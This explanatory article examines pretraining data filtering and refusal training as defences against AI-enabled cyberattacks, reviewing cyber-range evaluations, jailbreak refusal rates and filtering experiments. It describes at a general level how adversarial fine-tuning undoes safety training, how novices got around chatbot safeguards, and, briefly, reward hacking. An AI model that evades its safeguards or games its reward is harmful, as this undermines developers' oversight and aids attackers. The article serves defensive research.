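# Data curation and reinforcement learning as defences against the misuse of AI models for cyberattacks

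## What the two defences are meant to prevent

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can read, write and run software, and both attackers and defenders of computers need these skills. Companies that build such models try to limit the help that attackers get from them, and two of their methods are applied during training. In data curation, developers leave chosen material out of the training data to limit what the model is able to do. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, can make a model decline harmful requests that it would be able to carry out. Both methods are difficult to apply because most knowledge about attacking computers is dual-use, meaning that it is useful for both attack and defence. A person who repairs a flaw, for example, has to understand it about as well as a person who exploits it.

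### The stages of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone make it do something it should not. An exploit is the working code, or series of steps, that uses a vulnerability to take control of a system. Many vulnerabilities are ordinary bugs, and an expert may need a long time to build a reliable exploit from one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so defenders have no patch for it.

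Exploits are only part of an attack. *Hacking with AI*, a 2024 report by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, condenses a standard catalogue of attackers' methods into five stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker collects information about the target, such as staff names, email addresses and software versions. Gaining access means getting a first foothold with a stolen password or an exploit. In privilege escalation and lateral movement, the attacker acquires further privileges and moves to more valuable machines. Impact is the attacker's goal, such as encrypting files for ransom or copying them out. Evasion of defences covers everything the attacker does to avoid detection throughout the attack.

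According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traced 88% of incidents at large organisations to four entry routes: exploiting public-facing applications, exploiting remote services, misusing valid accounts, and phishing (tricking people with fake messages). A phishing email takes convincing prose and very little hacking knowledge, so removing every exploit from a model's training data would not make phishing any harder.

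### What current models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their attack skills partly in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI found at the end of 2025 that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the version AISI tested first succeeded in 3 attempts out of 10, and a later version in 6 out of 10. From the April result, AISI concluded only that the model could attack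 small and weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network.

The newest finding, from 1 December 2026, is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which tested models on a cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. The models had to win administrative control of the Windows machines in a fictional company's research division, and AISI gave them only that objective. Two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

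The test gives strong evidence about the middle of an attack, from foothold to control, but covers other stages less well. A faulty router setting let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the result is weak evidence about gaining access. Evasion was also largely untested because no security team was watching the network. AISI had also switched off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The security firm Irregular found similar unevenness using separate tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, but 52% on evasion, and had no success against fully hardened targets. Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC, warned against reading the AISI result as proof that AI can reliably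 break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the figures measure the models' ability. A member of the public who asked the same models to do the same thing would first face several obstacles.

### Where training can intervene

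Developers build a model in stages, and pretraining is the first and largest. The model processes a huge amount of text and code, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Pretraining therefore lowers the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the training data.

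If the training data include write-ups of exploits and the source code of attack tools, a model that learns to predict those documents well also learns some of what they contain. Data filtering removes such documents, or single tokens within them, before the model learns from them. The sum in the formula then excludes the removed text, so training no longer pushes the parameters towards predicting it.

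Post-training turns a pretrained model, which continues text, into a useful assistant. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an overview from an industry body to which the large American developers belong, describes safety training as a sequence of two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Some decline a request, such as one for help with ransomware, while others explain a defensive concept in full. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces its own answers, and each receives a score that depends on both the request and the answer. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, with the aim of raising the average score.

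The effect of the training depends on who or what scores the model's answers. In the Forum's example of human feedback, security experts compare two answers to an ambiguous question, one with detailed attack techniques and one that explains the same attack from the defender's side. In AI feedback, another model compares the answers using written principles. Refusal training uses these methods to give the model a high score when it declines a harmful request or limits its answer to something safe.

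The score can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Rewarding a model for solving security exercises makes it better at attacking computers, so reinforcement learning can add to the abilities a model gains in pretraining as well as restrain them. Developers can therefore extend data curation to post-training by leaving out cyber tasks. The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 are directly relevant to this choice.

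### Lacking an ability and declining to use it

Someone might give an AI model the source code of a file-sharing program that many companies run, point to a flaw in it, and ask for an exploit that would take over those companies' servers.

A model that lacks the ability will fail at this. It may describe the flaw in general terms and write code that crashes or does nothing, possibly in a confident tone. Rewording the request or claiming to be a security researcher will not help. The company that runs one of those servers and wants to know how exposed it is will get the same useless code as the criminal.

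A model that can write the exploit but has gone through refusal training will decline, and perhaps offer to fix the flaw instead. Its weights still contain everything it needs to write the exploit. If the same user then says the exploit is for an authorised test, the model may give a working exploit to a liar, or it may turn away an honest employee, which is a false refusal.

"Willingness" here means only the probability that a model will produce the harmful answer when asked. Researchers can measure it separately from ability. To measure ability, they test a model without its safeguards, as AISI did with Zero Energy, often using a helpful-only version that the developer keeps for this purpose. To measure willingness, they count refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, which use prompts written to get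 around refusals, compared with 59% for the less able GPT-5.6 Sol. However, these figures cover only OpenAI's own collection of jailbreaks, and attackers can invent others.

### Two kinds of attacker

How useful either defence is depends on the attacker's access to the model. Most people use a model like GPT-6 Astra over the internet. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and users can only send requests and read the answers. An attacker with only this access can reword a request, break it into innocent-looking pieces or lie about its purpose, and needs only one attempt to work. The developer can watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and retrain the model. If the model lacks the ability the attacker needs, clever wording helps little, although documents supplied with the request, or found by a model with web access, might provide some of what is missing.

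Other attackers can change the model itself because they have its weights, either because the developer published them (an open-weight model) or because someone stole them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the safety training that teaches a model to refuse changes its surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, and further training on harmful examples can undo it. Attackers do this adversarial fine-tuning on their own computers, so the developer can't stop it by closing an account. A model that lacks the capability is a better defence, because the attacker has to restore what is missing. How much better depends on the data, money and skill that takes.

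People who hold a model's weights will soon matter more. According to Help Net Security, Haigh cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and concluded that open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's will probably be available during 2027.

### Where the proposals came from

*On excluding dangerous information from training*, a short forum post by a writer with a background in cybersecurity, made an early case for filtering cyber knowledge out of training data. It proposed training a small classifier to find and remove offensive security material: records of specific vulnerabilities, exploitation techniques, the protections that exploits have to defeat, and the tools attackers use. The post argued that the filter could miss some of this material and still work, because models needed so many examples to learn anything. It also argued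 that filtering would do little harm to a model's other abilities, because the knowledge removed was "fairly narrow and self-contained". An attacker would then have to train an advanced model from scratch, or obtain the weights of one and fine-tune it. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, could have narrow models built for their work.

A commenter objected that a model ignorant of security will write insecure code, and that users in a hurry will put it on the internet. The author replied that programmers need to know the common kinds of bug and how to avoid them, so this material should stay in the data, but that they have no use for exploitation techniques or a list of last year's vulnerabilities. The reply is reasonable, but neither side had experimental evidence, and the whole proposal assumes that knowledge of how to avoid bugs can be cleanly separated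 from knowledge of how to exploit them.

A model trained without the filtered knowledge could still be dangerous if it were capable enough to look the material up and learn from it, or to reinvent it. The author expected such models to be well in the future, which now looks optimistic. In AISI's Zero Energy runs, models without internet access still formed hypotheses, tested them by experiment and built their own tools. These runs do not settle the matter, because they do not show how a model with filtered training data would have done.

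The Atlantic Council's report is from the same early period and is more relevant to refusals. In a week-long experiment in June 2023, four people, three of whom had never written code, played hacking games with help from either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT helped the novices produce working commands faster, but they were poorly equipped to notice its mistakes. Its built-in safeguards made it less useful to them, and they found ways around those safeguards. Four participants are too few to support strong conclusions, and some of the report's wider findings are out of date. For example, it found no evidence at the time that a language model could complete several stages of an attack unaided. It is still true, as the report observed, that the outputs that help a malicious hacker closely resemble those that help everyone else, which makes it hard to build a safeguard that blocks only the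 hacker's.

### What developers say they do

Developers now describe refusal training as standard practice and the removal of knowledge as close to research. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum grouped methods that keep knowledge or abilities out of a model under "capability limitations". Its examples were unlearning, which tries to erase a capability the model has already acquired, and training on plausible falsehoods. It called these techniques largely experimental and said that developers had not widely adopted them against cyber misuse. It described behaviour training in much more detail, including its weaknesses. The Forum said that this training is easy to undo and that it can lead to reward hacking, where a model finds answers that score well without being good, such as needlessly long ones.

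In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though each new model might be able to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company says that it trains its leading models to refuse or safely answer requests that would enable clear cyber abuse, while keeping them as helpful as possible for defence and education. The word "clear" matters because so much of the field is dual-use. OpenAI also says that no single kind of safeguard, including restricting knowledge, is enough alone. It concedes that no system could fully prevent misuse without severely harming defensive work.

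The company therefore adds safeguards outside the model's training, including vetted access for defenders and systems that monitor use. One such safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate detector that reads the conversation and can block it regardless of how the model would have answered. The classifier does not change the model's weights, so an attacker who runs their own copy of the model can leave it out.

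## Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering the pretraining data can hinder even an attacker who runs their own copy of the model, which a classifier cannot do. Filtering is difficult because it means finding a small amount of unwanted text among hundreds of millions of documents, and each mistake either leaves dangerous material in or removes useful material.

### How a filter works

Developers first have to define the unwanted domain in enough detail for a program to sort documents by it. They mostly do this with two sets of example documents, one that experts have labelled as unwanted and one from a neighbouring subject that the model should still learn, such as general biology.

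A program then scores every document in the training data for how likely it is to belong to the unwanted domain. The programs that need the least compute look for words from a list. A small language model trained on the labelled examples needs more compute but takes account of context, which matters for a word like "virus" that is used in both medicine and computer security. The developer picks a threshold, removes every document that scores above it, and pretrains a model from scratch on the rest. The model has to be trained from scratch because deleting a document doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

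To test whether a filter worked, researchers train a second model on unfiltered text and compare the two models' test scores. Both models have the same design and settings and train on the same amount of text, so the filtered model gets extra or repeated text to replace what the filter removed. A low score for the filtered model alone would not prove that the filter worked, since the model might have done badly anyway.

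### What the threshold decides

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, of which 100,000 (0.1%) are hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would remove 95,000 hazardous documents and leave 5,000 in the data. It would also remove 999,000 of the 99.9 million harmless documents, more than ten for every hazardous document removed.

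A lower threshold removes more of both kinds. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two rows cover the same 100 million documents. All the figures are invented but plausible.

| Threshold | Hazardous documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents lost | Hazardous share of what the filter removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1,000 | 4,995,000 | 2% |
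| Middle | 95% | 1% | 5,000 | 999,000 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 20,000 | 99,900 | 44% |

How much the 5,000 leftover documents matter depends on what is in them. A handful of detailed manuals could teach a model more than thousands of vague news reports. The 999,000 harmless documents lost are only 1% of the collection, but a filter makes most of its mistakes on documents that resemble the hazardous ones. A filter for dangerous virology will therefore remove a lot of vaccine research.

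### What researchers removed, and how they tested for it

The three main experiments described here removed biological, chemical or medical knowledge. None of them removed hacking skill, so their results may not carry over to it.

Two of the experiments use a test called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and was published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It is a proxy because the questions cover knowledge close to dangerous knowledge, not the dangerous knowledge itself. For example, one biology question asks which viral vector (a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Someone developing a gene therapy would also need to know this. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

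Multiple-choice tests measure what a model knows more than what it can do. A model may pick the right description of a laboratory technique without being able to guide anyone through it, or recognise the name of an exploitation technique without being able to write a working exploit. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP's biology questions in *Deep Ignorance* and acknowledge that real biological risk may also depend on other abilities, such as using tools.

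The multiple-choice format also lets models score well without the relevant knowledge. The team found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. Three other models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options. The team therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three got right and kept 868 "robust" ones. They also made a "cloze" version, in which they calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice, so the model never sees the four options together.

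### *Deep Ignorance*

Several companies had already mentioned filtering their pretraining data for safety, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the effect. Public accounts can still lack detail. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for sexually explicit material and personal data, and leaves the detection of individual harms to future versions.

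The *Deep Ignorance* team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-weight models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture of web pages, scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked instructions.

Their filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 biology papers. A document with fewer than two of these terms passes without further review, and about 92% of the 410 million web documents did. The rest can go on to a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on 198,184 documents labelled as unwanted or acceptable. The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that contain the listed terms. Its acceptable examples included WMDP's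 collection of texts on offensive cybersecurity, so the team in effect trained it to keep hacking material in the pretraining data.

Like the filter in the worked example, the blocklist flagged many documents that should have been kept. On a test set in which more than a third of the documents were unwanted, it caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. The team chose to accept such losses and set the classifier to remove a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage of training, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5. Using both the blocklist and the classifier throughout added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

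The paper concentrates on two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed everything that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the web documents (about 35 million) and 9.4% of the documents in the final stage. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep in the final stage.

| Model | Robust multiple-choice questions | Cloze questions | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
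|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the cloze questions but stayed nine or ten points above it on the multiple-choice questions. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, describes the results as close to random chance, which fits the cloze scores better. Skill at taking tests may account for some of the margin on the multiple-choice questions, but the scores don't show how much.

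General ability hardly changed. Scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and by 0.1 with the weak one. The average across the general tests rose with the weak filter, but mostly because of one reading comprehension test, so the rise looks more like noise than a benefit. None of these tests would reveal a gap in a narrow field close to the filtered one, and the researchers warn that removing so much text could affect the models in ways that standard tests miss.

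The filter might also have lowered the biology scores by removing so many quizzes that the models no longer knew how to answer one. To check this, the team trained the models further on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, which also excluded the unwanted biology. The unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one both gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain the gap between them.

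### Training the knowledge back in

Attackers can retrain open-weight models, so it is important how well the filter's effect survives retraining. The team tested this by fine-tuning their models on biology papers from WMDP's collection of unwanted texts, for 10,000 steps (updates of the model's parameters) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose, but they still ended below the unfiltered model's score from before fine-tuning.

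The team also protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a leading post-training method that scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering gave similar protection. After a small amount of fine-tuning on the biology papers, the biology scores of the model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' biology scores. A company that adapted a model with circuit breaking to its own documents might therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

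The obstacle is modest in absolute terms. One of these attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker capable of 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more. They think good training text may be scarcer than computing power, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. EleutherAI therefore calls filtering tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust. The group expects that enough high-quality data would defeat it, but hopes it will hold against attackers who are short of data.

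The attack used the collection that the test questions came from, which is better material than most attackers would have. This made the filter's task harder. However, the team had also built the filter from papers in that collection, so it suited the test unusually well. Equally dangerous text that looked different could have passed through the filter without affecting the scores.

### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

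Filtering gave much less protection once the missing information was in the prompt. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, then tested the models on the questions with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. The filter had removed facts, but the models could still understand a technical passage and use the information in it.

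A model with web access could look up the passages that were filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search, so the model would add less. That is a fair point about answering questions, but it is less reassuring when a model can act on what it reads.

Circuit breaking did reduce the models' ability to answer from the abstracts, so it complements filtering, and the combination also held up better against some other attacks. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. Because a filtered model can still use information it is given, the developer of a hosted model could connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users.

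The team also tried training on plausible falsehoods, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as an experimental method. They had Claude rewrite the unwanted papers to include errors and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This slightly slowed the fine-tuning attack on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests the false papers raised the models' biology scores more often than they lowered them. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the tests.

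Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from pretraining data sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. *Deep Ignorance* tested two models with 1.7 billion parameters, one trained with toxic text and one without, and the filtered model was more vulnerable to prompts containing many examples of harmful answers. Its explanation is that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to go along with harmful requests needs no particular knowledge and can arise even after filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. If this is right, filtering can limit a model's abilities but is a poor substitute for refusal training.

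### Anthropic's experiment

Also in August, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) published a smaller result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. They compared several ways of scoring documents, from simple lists of names to a large language model with written instructions. They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they used a model to write some.

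The large model with instructions did best on these artificial documents. It was too expensive to run over all the training data, so the researchers had a small fine-tuned classifier make a first selection and the large model check it. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked much better, so a developer who had relied on the scores from the artificial documents would have chosen the wrong filter. The researchers think that their artificial documents may have differed too much from real ones, and that written instructions captured the idea of harm less well than labelled examples did.

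With the small classifier and a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% relative reduction, although the drop is only 2.9 percentage points, because a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing. The calculation therefore counts only the part of each score above 25%:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. This is a sensible way to measure the effect, but small errors in the scores can change the result a lot. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points either way, and if both were off by that much, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so there was little knowledge for filtering to remove.

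The same calculation allows a rough comparison with *Deep Ignorance*. On all of WMDP's biology questions, including the easily guessed ones, that paper's weak filter lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 41.2%, a relative reduction of 42%. The reduction was 50% on the robust questions and 84% on the cloze questions. The measured reduction therefore depends heavily on the form of the test, and the two teams' results may differ as much because of their tests as because of their filters. The models, training data and subjects also differed.

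Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code at this threshold. Results in mathematics were too noisy to show a clear pattern. When they made the filter more aggressive, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

When a long, mostly harmless document contains one dangerous paragraph, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the paragraph or discard the harmless text around it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to avoid this by filtering individual tokens. In models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they removed medical knowledge and tried to preserve biology. Medical knowledge served as a harmless stand-in that small models can learn well enough for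 researchers to measure.

The researchers needed a label for every token, and there were too many for people to label by hand. They used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Another model identified 600 of these features as medical. The researchers labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. This let them catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only its last word. They then used these labels to train a small classifier that takes little compute, and ran it over all the training data.

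They tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. Loss masking keeps a medical token as context for later words but does not directly train the model to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the token never reaches the model. Removal is more thorough but leaves gaps in the text.

To compare token and document filtering fairly, the researchers trained 521-million-parameter models at many filtering thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology. This matters for any dual-use subject, because useful and dangerous material often appear in the same document.

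The effect also grew with model size. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. After further training to answer questions, the largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Their free-form answers to health questions were often nonsense, such as one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

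The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned from the filtered data. An attacker who has medical text and the model's weights can teach it the subject again with far less effort than that factor suggests. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. This took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues had published with WMDP. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many as after RMU. Token removal's advantage over document filtering may be smaller than these figures suggest. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that models of up to about 1 billion parameters needed only 1.3 to 2.2 times as much retraining after token filtering as after document filtering.

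Token removal also worked well with refusal training. The researchers taught their largest models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal declined about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary ones. The model with document filtering declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A model may therefore not need to know a dangerous subject to recognise and decline questions about it. The researchers suspect, though, that the model only learns to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In a related test, filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer might be unable to teach a filtered model to answer questions about one branch and decline those about another.

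When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, even a small rise in the error rate weakened the filter considerably. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, as in the first row of the worked example, and then training a larger model, which can learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. But the more aggressive filters still lowered performance in every subject.

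Filtering may not keep becoming more effective as models grow. The models in these experiments, including those with 1.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, were tiny by current standards, so the results can't settle the question. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that much more capable models could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few examples in the prompt. Filtering would then become less effective beyond some size.

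Developers want to remove the tokens from which a model learns a subject, but a classifier finds tokens about the subject, and these are not always the same. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that traces a model's abilities back to particular pieces of training data. Its developers trained one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models on text rich in the missing biology and traced which tokens did most to improve its answers to WMDP questions. They then repeated the training without the most influential 10% of tokens. The model's error on the questions rose 21 times as much as when they left out a random 10%. This suggests that the model learns much of the subject from a small share of the text. But they compared their method only with random removal, so the result does not show how much it would improve on an ordinary classifier.

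Rathi and Radford consider dual-use information a hard case for any filter of this kind, because developers want to control what the model will do for a particular user, and a filter removes the knowledge for everyone. For hosted models, they suggest giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. The developer would not have to pretrain the second model from scratch. It could teach the removed material to a copy of the filtered model, which should be reasonably cheap for a company that already has the data.

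## Can hacking skill be separated from programming skill?

The experiments on data filtering removed biological, chemical or medical knowledge, most of which a programmer can do without. Hacking is harder to mark off. Attackers and programmers use the same languages and operating systems, and they often learn from the same documents. The case for filtering cyber data depends on four claims:

1. A model's skill at attacking computers comes from identifiable data, such as write-ups of exploits.
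2. Developers can remove that data without making the model worse at ordinary programming.
3. A model trained without the data cannot rebuild the skill from its general abilities.
4. People who defend computers lose less from the removal than attackers do.

A filter could still help if these claims were only partly true. For example, one that only slowed down unskilled attackers might be worth having if it didn't make the model less useful to programmers. But a developer who relies on filtering as the main defence needs all four claims to be true.

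### Where the skill comes from

The best reason to think that hacking skill comes from particular documents is that a person can write good business software for decades without learning how attackers bypass an operating system's protections or how their tools work.

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that filtering doesn't remove the main source of danger, which is the general ability to reason and write code. Many attacks don't depend on remembered exploits, because an attacker can study how a system works, infer where it is weak and build a new exploit. Much obscure software never appeared in the training data, so there is nothing about it to filter out. This is a position paper and reports no experiment with filtered data.

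The same paper gives some reasons to doubt that general ability is enough. It explains that good hacking agents are hard to train because records of complex real attacks are scarce and most agents have not learned to use specialist security tools. Neither problem would matter much if a good programmer were automatically a good hacker. In the paper's table of the best results, from early 2026, agents solved 78.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary software repairs, but only 28.9% in CyberGym, where the agent gets a whole software project and has to produce an input that triggers a vulnerability.

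That gap is weak evidence, since the CyberGym projects are larger and the task is harder in other ways too. Later models are also much better at this kind of work, as GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on Irregular's exploitation tasks suggests. Hacking probably draws on both general programming skill and specialised knowledge. Finding a flaw mostly requires reading code carefully, which any good programming model has to do. Building a reliable exploit from the flaw takes more specialised knowledge, so a filter is more likely to affect that step.

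### Four documents a filter would have to judge

A public vulnerability report names a product, the affected versions and the kind of flaw. Administrators use it to decide what to update, and attackers use it to look for machines that nobody has updated. Such reports would be fairly easy to filter, because they follow a standard form and programmers rarely need a list of old flaws. But removing them would achieve little, because they are short and public, so an attacker can paste one into the prompt. In the biology experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, the filtered models used supplied information almost as well as the unfiltered one.

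Patches are harder to filter out of training data. For example, a programmer might add one line that checks the length of an incoming message before the program copies it. Anyone who compares the old and new versions learns that the program used to accept messages of any length. A filter that searched for security terms would miss this patch, because it need not mention an attack and looks like many other code changes. Broadening the filter enough to catch it would also remove many of the examples from which a model learns to repair software.

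A security textbook might have one chapter on storing passwords safely and another on how attackers take over a running program. The token filter that Rathi and Radford tested on medical text could in principle keep the first chapter and drop the second. But medicine has a large vocabulary of its own, which gave their filter an advantage. A cyber filter would lack that advantage, because a chapter on exploitation shares most of its terms with a chapter on how programs run.

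The last example is a manual on memory management. In languages such as C, the programmer has to reserve blocks of memory and release them afterwards. The manual explains where a program keeps its data, and what goes wrong if the program writes past the end of a block or uses one it has already released. Programmers read this to prevent crashes, but attackers need the same knowledge to turn a crash into control of the machine. A developer who wants a model to write good C has to keep the manual in the training data, even though it also teaches the basics behind many exploits.

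So the material that is easiest to remove is also the easiest for an attacker to supply again, and the material that would help most with a new exploit often explains how software works. A narrow filter may therefore leave much of the hacking skill in place, while a broad one damages programming ability. Tests of filtering's side effects have not established how bad this trade-off is. Anthropic's filter, for example, caused no significant drop on a test of code, but the weapons knowledge it removed has little overlap with programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes broad domains of knowledge from narrow behaviours, but exploit writing is hard to place in either category because it is a narrow use of a broad domain that developers want to keep.

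### Rebuilding the skill from general ability

One experiment comes close to directly testing whether a model can make up for missing cyber data. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained filtered models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on web text, code, general scientific papers and virology, leaving out collections on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The larger the models were, the further the filtered ones fell behind unfiltered ones on the missing subjects, though they stayed close on everything else.

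The researchers suspect that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, whereas larger models increasingly learn things they can learn only from specialised text. This is encouraging for filtering, because if general ability could fill the gap, the gap should shrink as models grow.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about hacking. The cybersecurity collection consisted of academic papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, and made up only 0.25% of the full training mixture. The researchers sorted text by source, so any hacking tutorials among the web pages or attack tools among the code stayed in. They measured how well the models predicted the papers, averaged this with the scores for other missing subjects, and set no hacking tasks. The sentence they chose to illustrate the cybersecurity results is about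 tricking a machine-learning model into misclassifying its input, rather than breaking into a company's servers. The largest model was also far smaller than those that now complete simulated attacks.

A model should find it easier to rebuild missing knowledge in software than in biology. A program runs in seconds and either crashes or doesn't, so a model with access to a computer can test an idea, look at the result and try again. If it understands how memory works, it could discover by experiment some of what it would have learned from an exploit manual. The equivalent experiment in biology needs a laboratory. Zhuo and colleagues point out that an agent can also look up what it lacks. Anthropic's comparison involving Claude Opus 5 offers evidence on this claim from a much more capable model, although it concerns cyber tasks in later training and not the pretraining data.

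Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of the biology experiments, is also cautious about relying on filtering. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat it as a robust solution, and expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to hold up as models improve. The post's stricter goal is for open-weight models neither to learn a dangerous subject, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, nor to be able to reason about it when given the facts. This goal fits computer security badly, because a model that could not reason about a vulnerability described to it could not help fix it either.

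### What defenders would lose

Most people who program with AI have no use for exploits. Developers could keep a separate model, with the missing hacking knowledge restored, for the minority who attack systems professionally. If this worked, it would deprive criminals of a tool with little effect on most honest users.

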